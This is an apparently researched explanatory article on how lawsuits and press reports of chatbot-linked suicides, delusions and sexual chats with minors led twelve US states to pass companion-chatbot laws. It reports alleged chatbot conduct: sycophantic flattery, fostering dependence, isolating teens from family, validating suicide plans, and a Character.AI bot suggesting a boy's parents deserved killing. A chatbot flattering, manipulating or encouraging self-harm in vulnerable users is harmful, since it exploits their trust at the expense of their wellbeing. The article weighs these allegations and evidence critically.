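# How media reports of chatbot mental health harms turned into legislation

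## Companion chatbots and the laws in brief

A companion chatbot is a program that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations, as a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. Some companies sell chatbots for that purpose alone. Others sell general-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which many people also use for company and personal advice. From late 2024, lawsuits and news reports in the United States linked both kinds of product to suicides, delusions and sexual conversations with minors. State legislatures responded quickly. New York's first law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, and twelve states had passed such laws by September 2026. That autumn, California and New York each added a second, stricter law while Congress was still considering several bills.

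### How a chatbot produces its replies

Each of these products runs on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The model takes in text and calculates the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 200-word reply takes between 200 and 300 such rounds. Because of the random draw, the same message can produce a careful answer one time and a harmful one the next, so a single test is weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves across millions of users.

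Developers set the model's adjustable numbers by training it. In the first and longest stage, they run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly make small changes to the numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* defines a generative system as one that produces content that "emulates the structure and characteristics" of its training data. A model that has completed only this first stage will continue almost any text in the same voice, such as a love letter from its opening lines.

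Chatbots' agreeable manner comes mostly from a later stage of training, which uses human ratings. Developers show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They use many thousands of these choices to train a second model that scores replies, so that a wider gap between two scores means a person is more likely to prefer the higher-scoring reply. They then have the chatbot generate many replies and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely. Developers now have other AI models do much of the rating by applying written principles, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

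This stage trains a chatbot to be polite and patient and to decline some requests. It can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. People often prefer the reply that takes their side, and the scores reflect that preference. A rater judges one reply, or at most one conversation, and cannot see later effects on the user, such as lost sleep or a break with family.

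A trained model keeps no record of what it has just produced, so for each reply the software sends it the whole conversation, up to a maximum length called the context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software cuts or summarises the oldest part. The text in the window, including the chatbot's own earlier messages, shapes the reply, so a conversation that has turned dark or romantic tends to continue that way. In a very long exchange, the operator's instructions may be only the first page of several hundred.

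Those instructions also define the chatbot's persona, the character it plays. In most products, a persona is a few paragraphs of text, hidden from the user, that give the character a name, a history, a way of speaking and perhaps a relationship to the user. One model can play thousands of personas at once.

Persistent memory works similarly. The software either keeps a list of facts about the user ("has a sister called Ana, is afraid of the dentist") or searches old conversations for passages relevant to the new message. It then places these facts or passages in the context window before the model replies. This looks to the user like being remembered. An operator can switch the feature off, or limit it for some users, without retraining the model.

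The same goes for the filters that many operators run beside the model, smaller programs that scan messages for signs of suicidal intent or sexual content and can block a reply or replace it with a helpline number. This affects who can comply with a law, because the operator, meaning the company or other legal person that makes a chatbot available to users, often rents its model from another firm. It then has little say over the training but nearly full control of the persona, memory, filters and screen. Most of the duties in state laws concern the parts the operator controls. Eichen and Leong (2026) explained in *Chatbot laws*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, that all twelve laws regulate the operator, whichever company supplied the model. Georgia's law and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) both exempt a developer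 whose model a separate operator has turned into a companion.

### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

Three companion apps come up often in the debate. Character.AI lets users write and share personas, so a new user can choose from a huge range of film heroes, invented boyfriends and imitation therapists. Replika gives each user a single companion whose face and body the user can design. Nomi is similar to Replika and promotes its long memory. Companion apps commonly make money from subscriptions, and users who have grown attached are more likely to keep paying.

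People use assistants for help with homework, code or a letter to the landlord, and an assistant usually doesn't play a character with an invented biography. But the underlying technology is the same as in companion chatbots, and the large assistants now have persistent memory, lifelike voices and adjustable personalities. A user can also ask an assistant to play a girlfriend. The two products differ mostly in marketing and default settings, and some of the most serious allegations concern assistants. California's second law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who had been using ChatGPT.

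For this reason most legislatures have defined the companion chatbot by what it can do. California's first law, SB 243, covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. Rowe (2025), in *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*, therefore listed OpenAI with Character.AI and Replika among the companies the law binds. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska went further and dropped the idea of a relationship. According to Eichen and Leong, their laws cover any conversational service open to the general public that mainly simulates human conversation. New York's second law covers any system that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", according to the bill text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). It exempts only narrow uses such as customer service.

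Other states define companion chatbots more narrowly, and it is less certain whether their laws cover assistants. Hawaii and Georgia, in nearly identical wording, count a system as a companion if its design simulates a sustained relationship by doing all three of these things: retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. ChatGPT clearly can do the first and the third. A company's lawyers could dispute whether it asks emotional questions unprompted and whether anyone designed it to simulate a relationship. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported for the broadcaster NPR that technology firms were seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products.

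### How a bill becomes law, and what a preprint is

A state law begins as a bill that a member introduces in one chamber of the legislature. The bill goes to a committee, and in many states the staff then write a committee analysis, which explains the proposal to legislators before they vote, cites the evidence for it and often lists its supporters and opponents. The committee hears witnesses, may amend the text, and votes on whether to advance it. If the full chamber passes the bill, the second chamber repeats the process (except in Nebraska, which has only one chamber). If the two chambers pass different versions, one accepts the other's changes or a joint conference committee settles on a common text. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. Legislators can override a veto, usually by a two-thirds vote, but they seldom do. A signed law may take effect at once or after a delay of a year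 or more, during which operators can prepare and opponents can sue.

Amendments can change a bill substantially. In mid-April 2026, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Curbing Harmful AI Technology (CHAT) Act* (2026) would still have added a full definition of companion chatbots to the state's code. The measure that took effect on May 22 instead orders a study of how Tennessee might regulate chatbots, according to the State of Tennessee's *2026 Tracked & Passed Legislation* (2026). A conference committee of the Hawaii State Legislature (2026) replaced the term "conversational artificial intelligence service" in that state's bill with the "AI companion" described above. Arizona's bill passed both chambers, but Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it in June 2026.

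Committee papers on chatbots rely on research that was very new when legislators read it. Some of it had appeared only as preprints, which are papers that researchers release before independent experts have reviewed them for a journal or conference. Review often takes many months, and it catches some errors but not all. A preprint may later appear in a journal unchanged or with weaker claims, or it may never appear in one. Research on chatbots and mental health belongs both to AI, where preprints are the normal way to announce results, and to medicine, where readers are more wary of them because a wrong finding can affect patients.

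### The twelve states

In September 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, by the DLA Piper lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson, counted twelve states with laws on companion chatbots. Three of the laws were in force and nine were to start in 2027. The table gives each state's first such law. Exact dates for 2027 come from the text of Georgia's law, Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), and a WashU Law list covering Idaho and Nebraska.

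| State | Law | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| New York | S 3008C | In force since November 5, 2025 |
| California | SB 243 | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Hawaii | SB 3001 (Act 248) | In force since July 14, 2026 |
| Oregon | SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 |
| Washington | HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 |
| Georgia | SB 540 | July 1, 2027 |
| Idaho | S 1297 | July 1, 2027 |
| Nebraska | LB 525 | July 1, 2027 |
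| Colorado | HB 1263 | 2027 |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | 2027 |
| Iowa | SF 2417 | 2027 |
| Rhode Island | S 2195 | 2027 |

In June 2026, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with such laws but named only eleven, and Hawaii's bill was still awaiting the governor's decision. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), from the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, also lists Maine, New Hampshire and Utah as states with enacted laws, but those three laws regulate something other than companion chatbots. Maine's requires businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with a chatbot that could pass for a person, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). Utah's covers mental health chatbots. The ABA Journal reported that New Hampshire extended its child endangerment law to chatbots that, among other things, solicit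 sexually explicit conduct from children, and that Texas banned using AI to encourage self-harm or violence.

New companion chatbot laws since September have come from states already in the table. Michigan's bill had passed one chamber and was still pending in November. That month, Gluck and Fryc put the year's total at about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Pennsylvania's Senate had passed a bill by August, and its House passed another on September 28 by 133 votes to 70, with thirty Republicans joining all the Democrats, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026).

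The main dates are these:

- October 2024: a mother in Florida brings the first wrongful-death suit against a companion chatbot company, Character.AI, after her son's suicide.
- October 13, 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom of California signs SB 243. Some headlines called it the first law of its kind, but New York's was already on the books and would take effect before it, as Davis Polk (2025) pointed out. SB 243 was the first with protections specifically for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.
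- November 5, 2025: New York's first law takes effect. California's follows on January 1, 2026.
- March 2026: Oregon and Washington enact their laws.
- July 14, 2026: Governor Josh Green of Hawaii signs Act 248, which takes effect the same day and brings the number of states to twelve.
- September 10, 2026: Newsom signs SB 1119, California's second law, as one of thirteen bills on children's safety online. OpenAI supported it, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported.
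- October 28, 2026: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs S9051B, the state's second law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, nine weeks later, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

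## The deaths, lawsuits and news reports that drew lawmakers in

The legislators who wrote these laws kept returning to a handful of young people. Sewell Setzer III, Juliana Peralta and a teenager in Texas had used Character.AI, and Adam Raine had used ChatGPT. In November 2025 seven more people or their families sued OpenAI. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the plaintiffs' court papers, which no jury has tested. (In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour.)

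### Three families against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, filed a federal lawsuit against Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired both men. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn her son into a romantic and sexual relationship and encouraged him in the last moments of his life. Her lawyers stressed that the app had almost nothing in place to protect him or alert an adult, according to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026). Garcia also said a product designed mainly for sexual roleplay had presented itself as a friend, a partner and even a psychotherapist.

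In a brief quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character.AI's lawyers argued that Garcia was suing over speech protected by the First Amendment, and compared her claims to failed suits over music, films and video games. They also argued that product liability law does not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas". In May 2025, the judge declined to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds.

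In December 2024 a Texas family also sued. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state's second law, summarises the allegations: Character.AI chatbots groomed an autistic teenage boy, encouraged self-harm, drew him into sexually explicit conversations, turned him against his parents and suggested that killing them would be a justified response to limits on his screen time. The message that NPR quoted from the complaint in 2024 was alarming, but less direct than the committee's paraphrase. In it, the chatbot said it was not surprised by news stories about children who kill their parents after years of abuse, and that it had no hope for the boy's parents.

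Juliana Peralta of Colorado was 13 when she died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Setzer. Her death did not enter the debate until her family sued in September 2025. The family alleges that Character.AI chatbots manipulated her emotions over several months, encouraged her to withdraw from other people and engaged her in highly sexual conversations.

In October 2025, before any of these cases reached a jury, the company announced a ban on users under 18, along with age verification and crisis resources, as the Assembly committee noted. A January 7, 2026 filing in Garcia's case showed that she had reached an agreement with all the defendants. Duffy reported for CNN, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, that they had also settled four other cases from Colorado, New York and Texas. Those four appear to include the Peralta and Texas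 suits.

At that point the companies had settled only "in principle", according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen the case. The parties did not disclose the terms. The settlement spared Garcia a trial, but it meant no court would decide whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

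### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26. They brought seven claims in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), including wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Under strict liability, a plaintiff must show that a product was defective and caused an injury, but not that the maker was careless.

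The parents allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the two firms that filed the suit. The other firm, Edelson PC (2026), also says the model made him psychologically dependent on it and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

Two of the allegations concern the software around the model. Fortune (2025) reported the day after the filing that, according to the family, OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them because the company put engagement and session length ahead of safety. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the family's claim that OpenAI had a tool for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations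 about self-harm. If these allegations are true, OpenAI could have stopped the conversations without retraining the model, which also makes the failure easy for a legislature to address.

On the day of the filing, OpenAI offered the family its sympathy and published a blog post listing safeguards it hoped to improve. A week later it announced parental controls, including alerts to parents when the system detects that a teenager is in acute distress.

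In its formal answer on November 25, 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company's lawyers wrote that Adam had told the chatbot of recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. They also argued that he had broken the terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to work, Metz reported for Bloomberg.

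OpenAI also said that the complaint included selected portions of the chats that needed more context. It submitted the full transcripts to the court under seal, so the public cannot use them to check the family's excerpts or the company's description of the rest.

### The November 2025 suits

On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, the two organisations behind Garcia's case, filed seven suits against OpenAI in California. Fortune (2025) reported that they accused the company of knowingly releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". Four of the seven people whose cases the suits described had died by suicide.

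| Person | Age | Who sued | Harm alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | His father | Death |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | His parents | Death |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 | His mother | Death |
| Joseph Ceccanti | 48 | His wife | Death |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Himself | Delusions, suicidal thoughts |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Herself | Delusions, suicidal thoughts |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Himself | Delusions |

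These details come from the lawyers' petition for one judge to handle all the California cases. A copy accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The lawyers give Enneking's age as 32 in their summary of his case, but as 26 in a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, warned that such a motion is "a partisan presentation".

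The petition covers the seven suits and the Raines' suit. The lawyers say that all eight people used GPT-4o and that all the harm occurred in or after April 2025. They blame the same features in every case: a persistent memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, a push to prolong each conversation, and availability at any hour.

OpenAI called the seven cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. It supported the request for a single judge, which the Raines opposed. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for twelve cases and put them on hold until a coordination judge took over.

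The litigation has grown since then. In July the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By December 1 Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 of them (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). A central dispute, which Character.AI's lawyers had raised in Florida, is whether a chatbot is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it beyond the reach of strict product liability. The families reply that the company chose a design that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that a design can be defective. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, also from December 1, described families still waiting to learn whether the law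 could hold the company responsible.

State governments have also begun to sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these later complaints share long identical passages. The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and the public its products were safe when they were not. A state can bring that claim without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

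Violence against other people entered the debate later. The Assembly committee's July 2026 list of cases includes a shooting that February in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier over posts about gun violence but had not alerted the police, and she had opened another account. Edelson PC, which is also suing over the attack, says Altman later apologised publicly.

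### Meta's rules for chats with children

Some of the pressure on lawmakers came from an investigation by the news agency Reuters. On August 14, 2025, twelve days before the Raines sued, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. Staff and contractors used it to decide which replies from Meta's chatbots were acceptable. The standards allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child, and gave sample replies, but did not allow it to describe sexual acts to a child during roleplay.

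Horwitz reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri announced an investigation the next day. In October Meta announced parental controls that limit which chatbots teenagers can use.

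The document is better evidence of Meta's intentions than a chat log, because a single bad reply might be due to chance, but people at Meta had considered such replies in advance and written that they were acceptable. It is not evidence that anyone came to harm, since it contains no conversation with a real child.

### From a chat log to a hearing room

The lawsuits began with private records. Chatbot operators keep users' conversations, which users can usually reread on a phone or computer, and a relative may find them there after a death. Charbel Habib of Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, suspected something was wrong after watching a video the boy had left. The security forces began examining Mathias's devices, and the family heard nothing for three months. Habib later reached lawyers in the United States, who filed suit in October.

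Lawyers choose the passages from the chat logs that best support their claims and quote them in a complaint. The complaint is normally a public document, and American law generally protects journalists from defamation claims if they report its contents fairly and accurately. Newspapers can then report conversations that only the family and the company could have seen before. Lawyers often encourage this coverage. Tech Justice Law's press release on the Raine case, dated August 26, 2025, the day of the filing, described the chats in its opening lines.

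A parent can then take the story to legislators in person. According to his office's *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*, Steve Padilla, the California senator who wrote SB 243, held a press conference at which Garcia appeared, and she testified for the bill at several hearings. Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the need for safeguards after learning of Adam Raine's death. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 seven weeks after the Raines sued.

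By the time a case reaches a committee, it may look better corroborated than it is. The SB 1119 analysis cites the law firms' own press release for the deaths of a 17-year-old in Georgia and a 23-year-old in Texas, whose details match Lacey's and Shamblin's, and an online newsletter for Raine. A legislator who had read the news, received Padilla's letter and heard about the case at a hearing might think three sources agreed, when all three could trace back to a single complaint.

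### Who selects the cases

A case can enter this process only if someone finds the chat logs. The user may have deleted them or locked the phone with a code that nobody else knows, and some families never think to look. Parents are probably more likely to search a teenager's devices than relatives are to search those of a 50-year-old who lived alone, though nobody appears to have measured this.

Law firms then choose among the families who come forward. In their petition, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law wrote that they were investigating "dozens of other potential claimants". A firm working without an upfront fee has good reason to prefer cases with a severe injury, a detailed chat log and a defendant that can pay. It may also look for facts that fit a legal theory it has already developed. The two groups say the Raine family's suit, the first against OpenAI, built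 "in large part" on the findings and claims from the Character.AI cases.

The same lawyers shaped many of the complaints. Tech Justice Law worked on Garcia's suit, helped prepare the Raines' and co-filed all seven in November 2025. Those complaints all describe flattery, dependence and isolation, and the resemblance may come partly from how the chatbots behave and partly from how the lawyers write. In the petition, the lawyers use the same phrase for all five deaths, "AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death", so these are not five independent findings of delusion.

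Newsrooms and legislators narrowed the set of cases further. Six of the eight people in the petition were adults, and three of those adults survived. But the Assembly committee listed only teenagers and young adults, and included only two of the seven November cases. That was reasonable for a bill about children, but it meant that the people lawmakers heard about most were younger than the typical plaintiff and more likely to have died.

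These cases leave out people whom a chatbot helped. Someone who called a crisis line because ChatGPT suggested it has no reason to sue, and the chatbot's operator may never learn about the call.

### What a single case can establish

An authentic chat log can prove that a model produced certain words in a conversation with a certain user. In these cases, that evidence is fairly strong. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies on the same chat history as the family's claims, and the company mainly disputes what the excerpts mean and what caused the death. A log can also show that safeguards failed, for example if a chatbot held a sexual conversation with a 13-year-old despite any protections the operator had installed.

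For some laws, that is nearly all the evidence a legislature needs. Few people would want to know how often a chatbot has sexual conversations with children before forbidding them. Lawsuits can also produce evidence that outside researchers cannot get. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, plaintiffs may learn what a company's staff knew and when. The Character.AI settlements ended Garcia's case before a trial could make such documents public.

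The cases cannot show how often such harm happens. According to the petition, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, including 67.7 million in the United States. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, around 9,500 of ChatGPT's American users would die by suicide in a year even if it had no effect, and some would leave behind conversations with it about suicide. Thirty-three lawsuits, several of them about people who survived, are therefore consistent with a chatbot raising the risk of suicide, lowering it or having no effect.

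A chat log also cannot prove that the user would have lived without the chatbot, because suicide usually has several causes. Each side instead points to the person's history. OpenAI cites Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. In the Habib case, Tech Justice Law (2026) stresses that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause. Neither argument is conclusive, because a harmful reply may most affect someone who has had suicidal thoughts before, and a teenager with no recorded problems may have hidden them.

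A civil jury has to decide whether the plaintiff's account is more likely than not to be true, after hearing experts and seeing far more of the logs than the public has. A verdict for the Raines would mean the jurors thought ChatGPT was probably a substantial factor in one boy's death. It would be weak evidence about the risk to other teenagers who use ChatGPT.

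## How common the harms are and whether chatbots cause them

Surveys show roughly how many people use chatbots for company. Researchers know much less about how many of those people come to harm, and less still about how often the chatbot causes it. In trials lasting several weeks, talking to a chatbot has mostly made little difference to users' mental health. But those trials involved adults and university students, whereas the laws mainly protect children.

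### How many people use chatbots for company

The most familiar figure is that 72% of respondents had used an AI companion at least once, from a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, conducted in April and May 2025. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) quotes the survey's definition of companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". The wording reproduced in Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, included ChatGPT or Claude when used "as companions", and excluded homework helpers.

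That definition is broad enough that a teenager who had once asked ChatGPT to talk like a film villain could truthfully answer yes. Some respondents may also have counted ordinary chatbot use, despite having seen the definition. Robb, who co-wrote the survey, raised that possibility with Education Week (2025), though he thought the true number was still large. Axios overstated the result when it reported that 72% of teenagers "use AI for companionship", because the figure includes anyone who had tried a companion once, for any reason.

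In the same survey, 52% of the teenagers used a companion at least a few times a month. A third used one for social interaction and relationships, which included practising conversation, flirting and mental health support, according to Government Technology's *California Lawmakers Worry AI Chatbots Harming Teens*.

Newer surveys measure what people do with AI, which avoids the problem of defining a companion. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) is based on a polling firm's March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Of those who used AI, 37% (about 32% of all the children) had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of that group sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do.

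*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) has one of the better samples of adults. Before a trial described below, 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, answered questions about their past year.

| Question | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used an AI companion | Americans aged 13–17, 2025 | 72% |
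| Uses one at least a few times a month | Same | 52% |
| Uses one for social interaction or relationships | Same | About 33% |
| Ever used an AI chatbot | Americans aged 9–17, 2026 | 67% |
| Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | AI users aged 9–17, 2026 | 37% |
| Used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | British adults | 33% |
| Does so daily | Same | 4% |

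About a third of teenagers and a third of adults have turned to AI for something personal, but far fewer do it every day. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of psychotherapy patients in Germany, cites estimates of about 25% to 50% for mental health support in particular. Some of the surveys behind that range covered the general population, and others covered only people who already used chatbots.

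Most people who use chatbots for emotional support use general-purpose assistants. Kirk and colleagues found that 68% had used products such as ChatGPT for this purpose, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people usually begin with a task. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who provoked it, and gets a sympathetic answer. The paper puts emotional support at roughly 3% of all conversations with ChatGPT and Claude. If the paper is right, a law covering only products sold as companions would miss most of the behaviour it was meant to regulate.

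### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

On October 27, 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis in a given week. It estimates that about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 people in the first category and 1.2 million in each of the other two. The three numbers can't be added up because some people belong to more than one category.

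These are the only figures of their kind at this scale, but they rest on automated detection of something very rare, so even a low error rate can distort them greatly. If the software wrongly flagged one in 2,000 ordinary users for psychosis or mania, 400,000 of the estimated 560,000 weekly cases would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote and compares it to screening for a rare disease. The software will also miss people who hide their distress or express it indirectly, so the true number could be higher or lower than the estimate.

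OpenAI did not break the numbers down by age, though nearly all the laws treat minors separately. It also did not report how many of the people flagged one week were flagged again the next. If each week's group were mostly new people, the yearly total would be many times the weekly figure. The company published no estimate of how many had been ill before they started using ChatGPT, and no information about what happened to them afterwards.

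The estimates therefore describe how often people in crisis talk to ChatGPT, whatever caused the crisis. They are still a good reason to require a crisis protocol, since a procedure for helping suicidal users is worth having even if the chatbot did nothing to make them suicidal.

### Delusions in patients' records

Psychiatrists have published reports of patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with a chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient had taken drugs that can bring on mania, and the chatbot then supported the resulting beliefs. The clinicians thought the chatbot was one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and deteriorating mental state, but not the primary cause.

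A case report like this can show that something is possible and help other doctors know what to ask about. But it has no comparison group, and doctors write up the cases they find unusual. The press often calls the phenomenon "AI psychosis", but *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, stresses that this is not an established diagnosis and that the reports cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The wider literature also contains little measurement. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 119 relevant articles, and those on psychosis mostly propose ways a chatbot might reinforce a delusion.

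Danish researchers searched the clinical notes of nearly 54,000 patients who had contact with the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They found 181 notes containing "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or variant spellings, Futurism reported. From these notes, they identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use might have been harmful. Worsened delusions were the most common problem, and others included possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

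The researchers probably missed some worrying cases beyond the 38 they found, because their search could find a case only if the patient mentioned a chatbot and the clinician wrote it down. Some of the 38 patients may not have been harmed by a chatbot, since the researchers inferred harm from notes written for another purpose. Their leader, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, had predicted in 2023 that chatbots could reinforce delusions, so he was not a neutral reader of the notes, although he was looking for something he had described beforehand.

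The order of events is also hard to establish. People entering a manic episode often sleep less and talk more, and chatbots are available at any hour. Heavy use can therefore be an early symptom of the illness, and may also make it worse. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know how much patients used chatbots before they fell ill, and compare that with use by similar people who stayed well.

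### What a count of deaths can show

The previous section estimated how many of ChatGPT's American users would die by suicide each year if the chatbot had no effect. The same calculation for teenagers who use companions is more relevant to the laws, because most of them give minors extra protection:

expected deaths per year = number of users × yearly suicide rate for people of that age

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recorded 9 suicides per 100,000 Americans aged 14 to 18 in 2021. About 22 million people are in that age group. If 52% of them use an AI companion at least a few times a month, as in the Common Sense survey, about 11 million are regular users. At the 2021 rate, about 1,000 of those users would die by suicide each year.

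About 1,100 regular users would die each year if companions raised the risk by 10%, and about 900 if they lowered it by 10%. Even a complete count of deaths would not show whether companions raise or lower the risk, because the rate of 9 in 100,000 is an average for all teenagers, and companion users may be lonelier than average. If 1,300 of them died, the 300 deaths above the expected 1,000 might be due to the chatbots or to the troubles that led those teenagers to use them.

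To test whether chatbots cause the harms, researchers would need to compare the count among users with the count among otherwise similar people. They could match users with non-users of the same age, sex and psychiatric history and follow both groups through medical records. They could also study changes that users did not choose. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would shut out under-18s, so researchers could compare 17-year-olds, who lost access, with 18-year-olds, who kept it. Most of the state laws start on different dates in 2027, which will allow comparisons between states. An operator could introduce a new safeguard for a random half of its users first.

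A conventional trial could not measure suicide directly. Because suicide is so rare, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise would need to follow about 18 million teenagers in each of two groups for a year, which is more people than the age group contains. Detecting a doubling would still take about 260,000 in each group. Existing trials have between 183 and about 2,000 participants and measure more common outcomes, such as loneliness, mood and attachment.

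### Trials lasting a few weeks

In a randomized trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so the groups start out alike and later differences are likely to come from the treatment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of chatbots, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Then they measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

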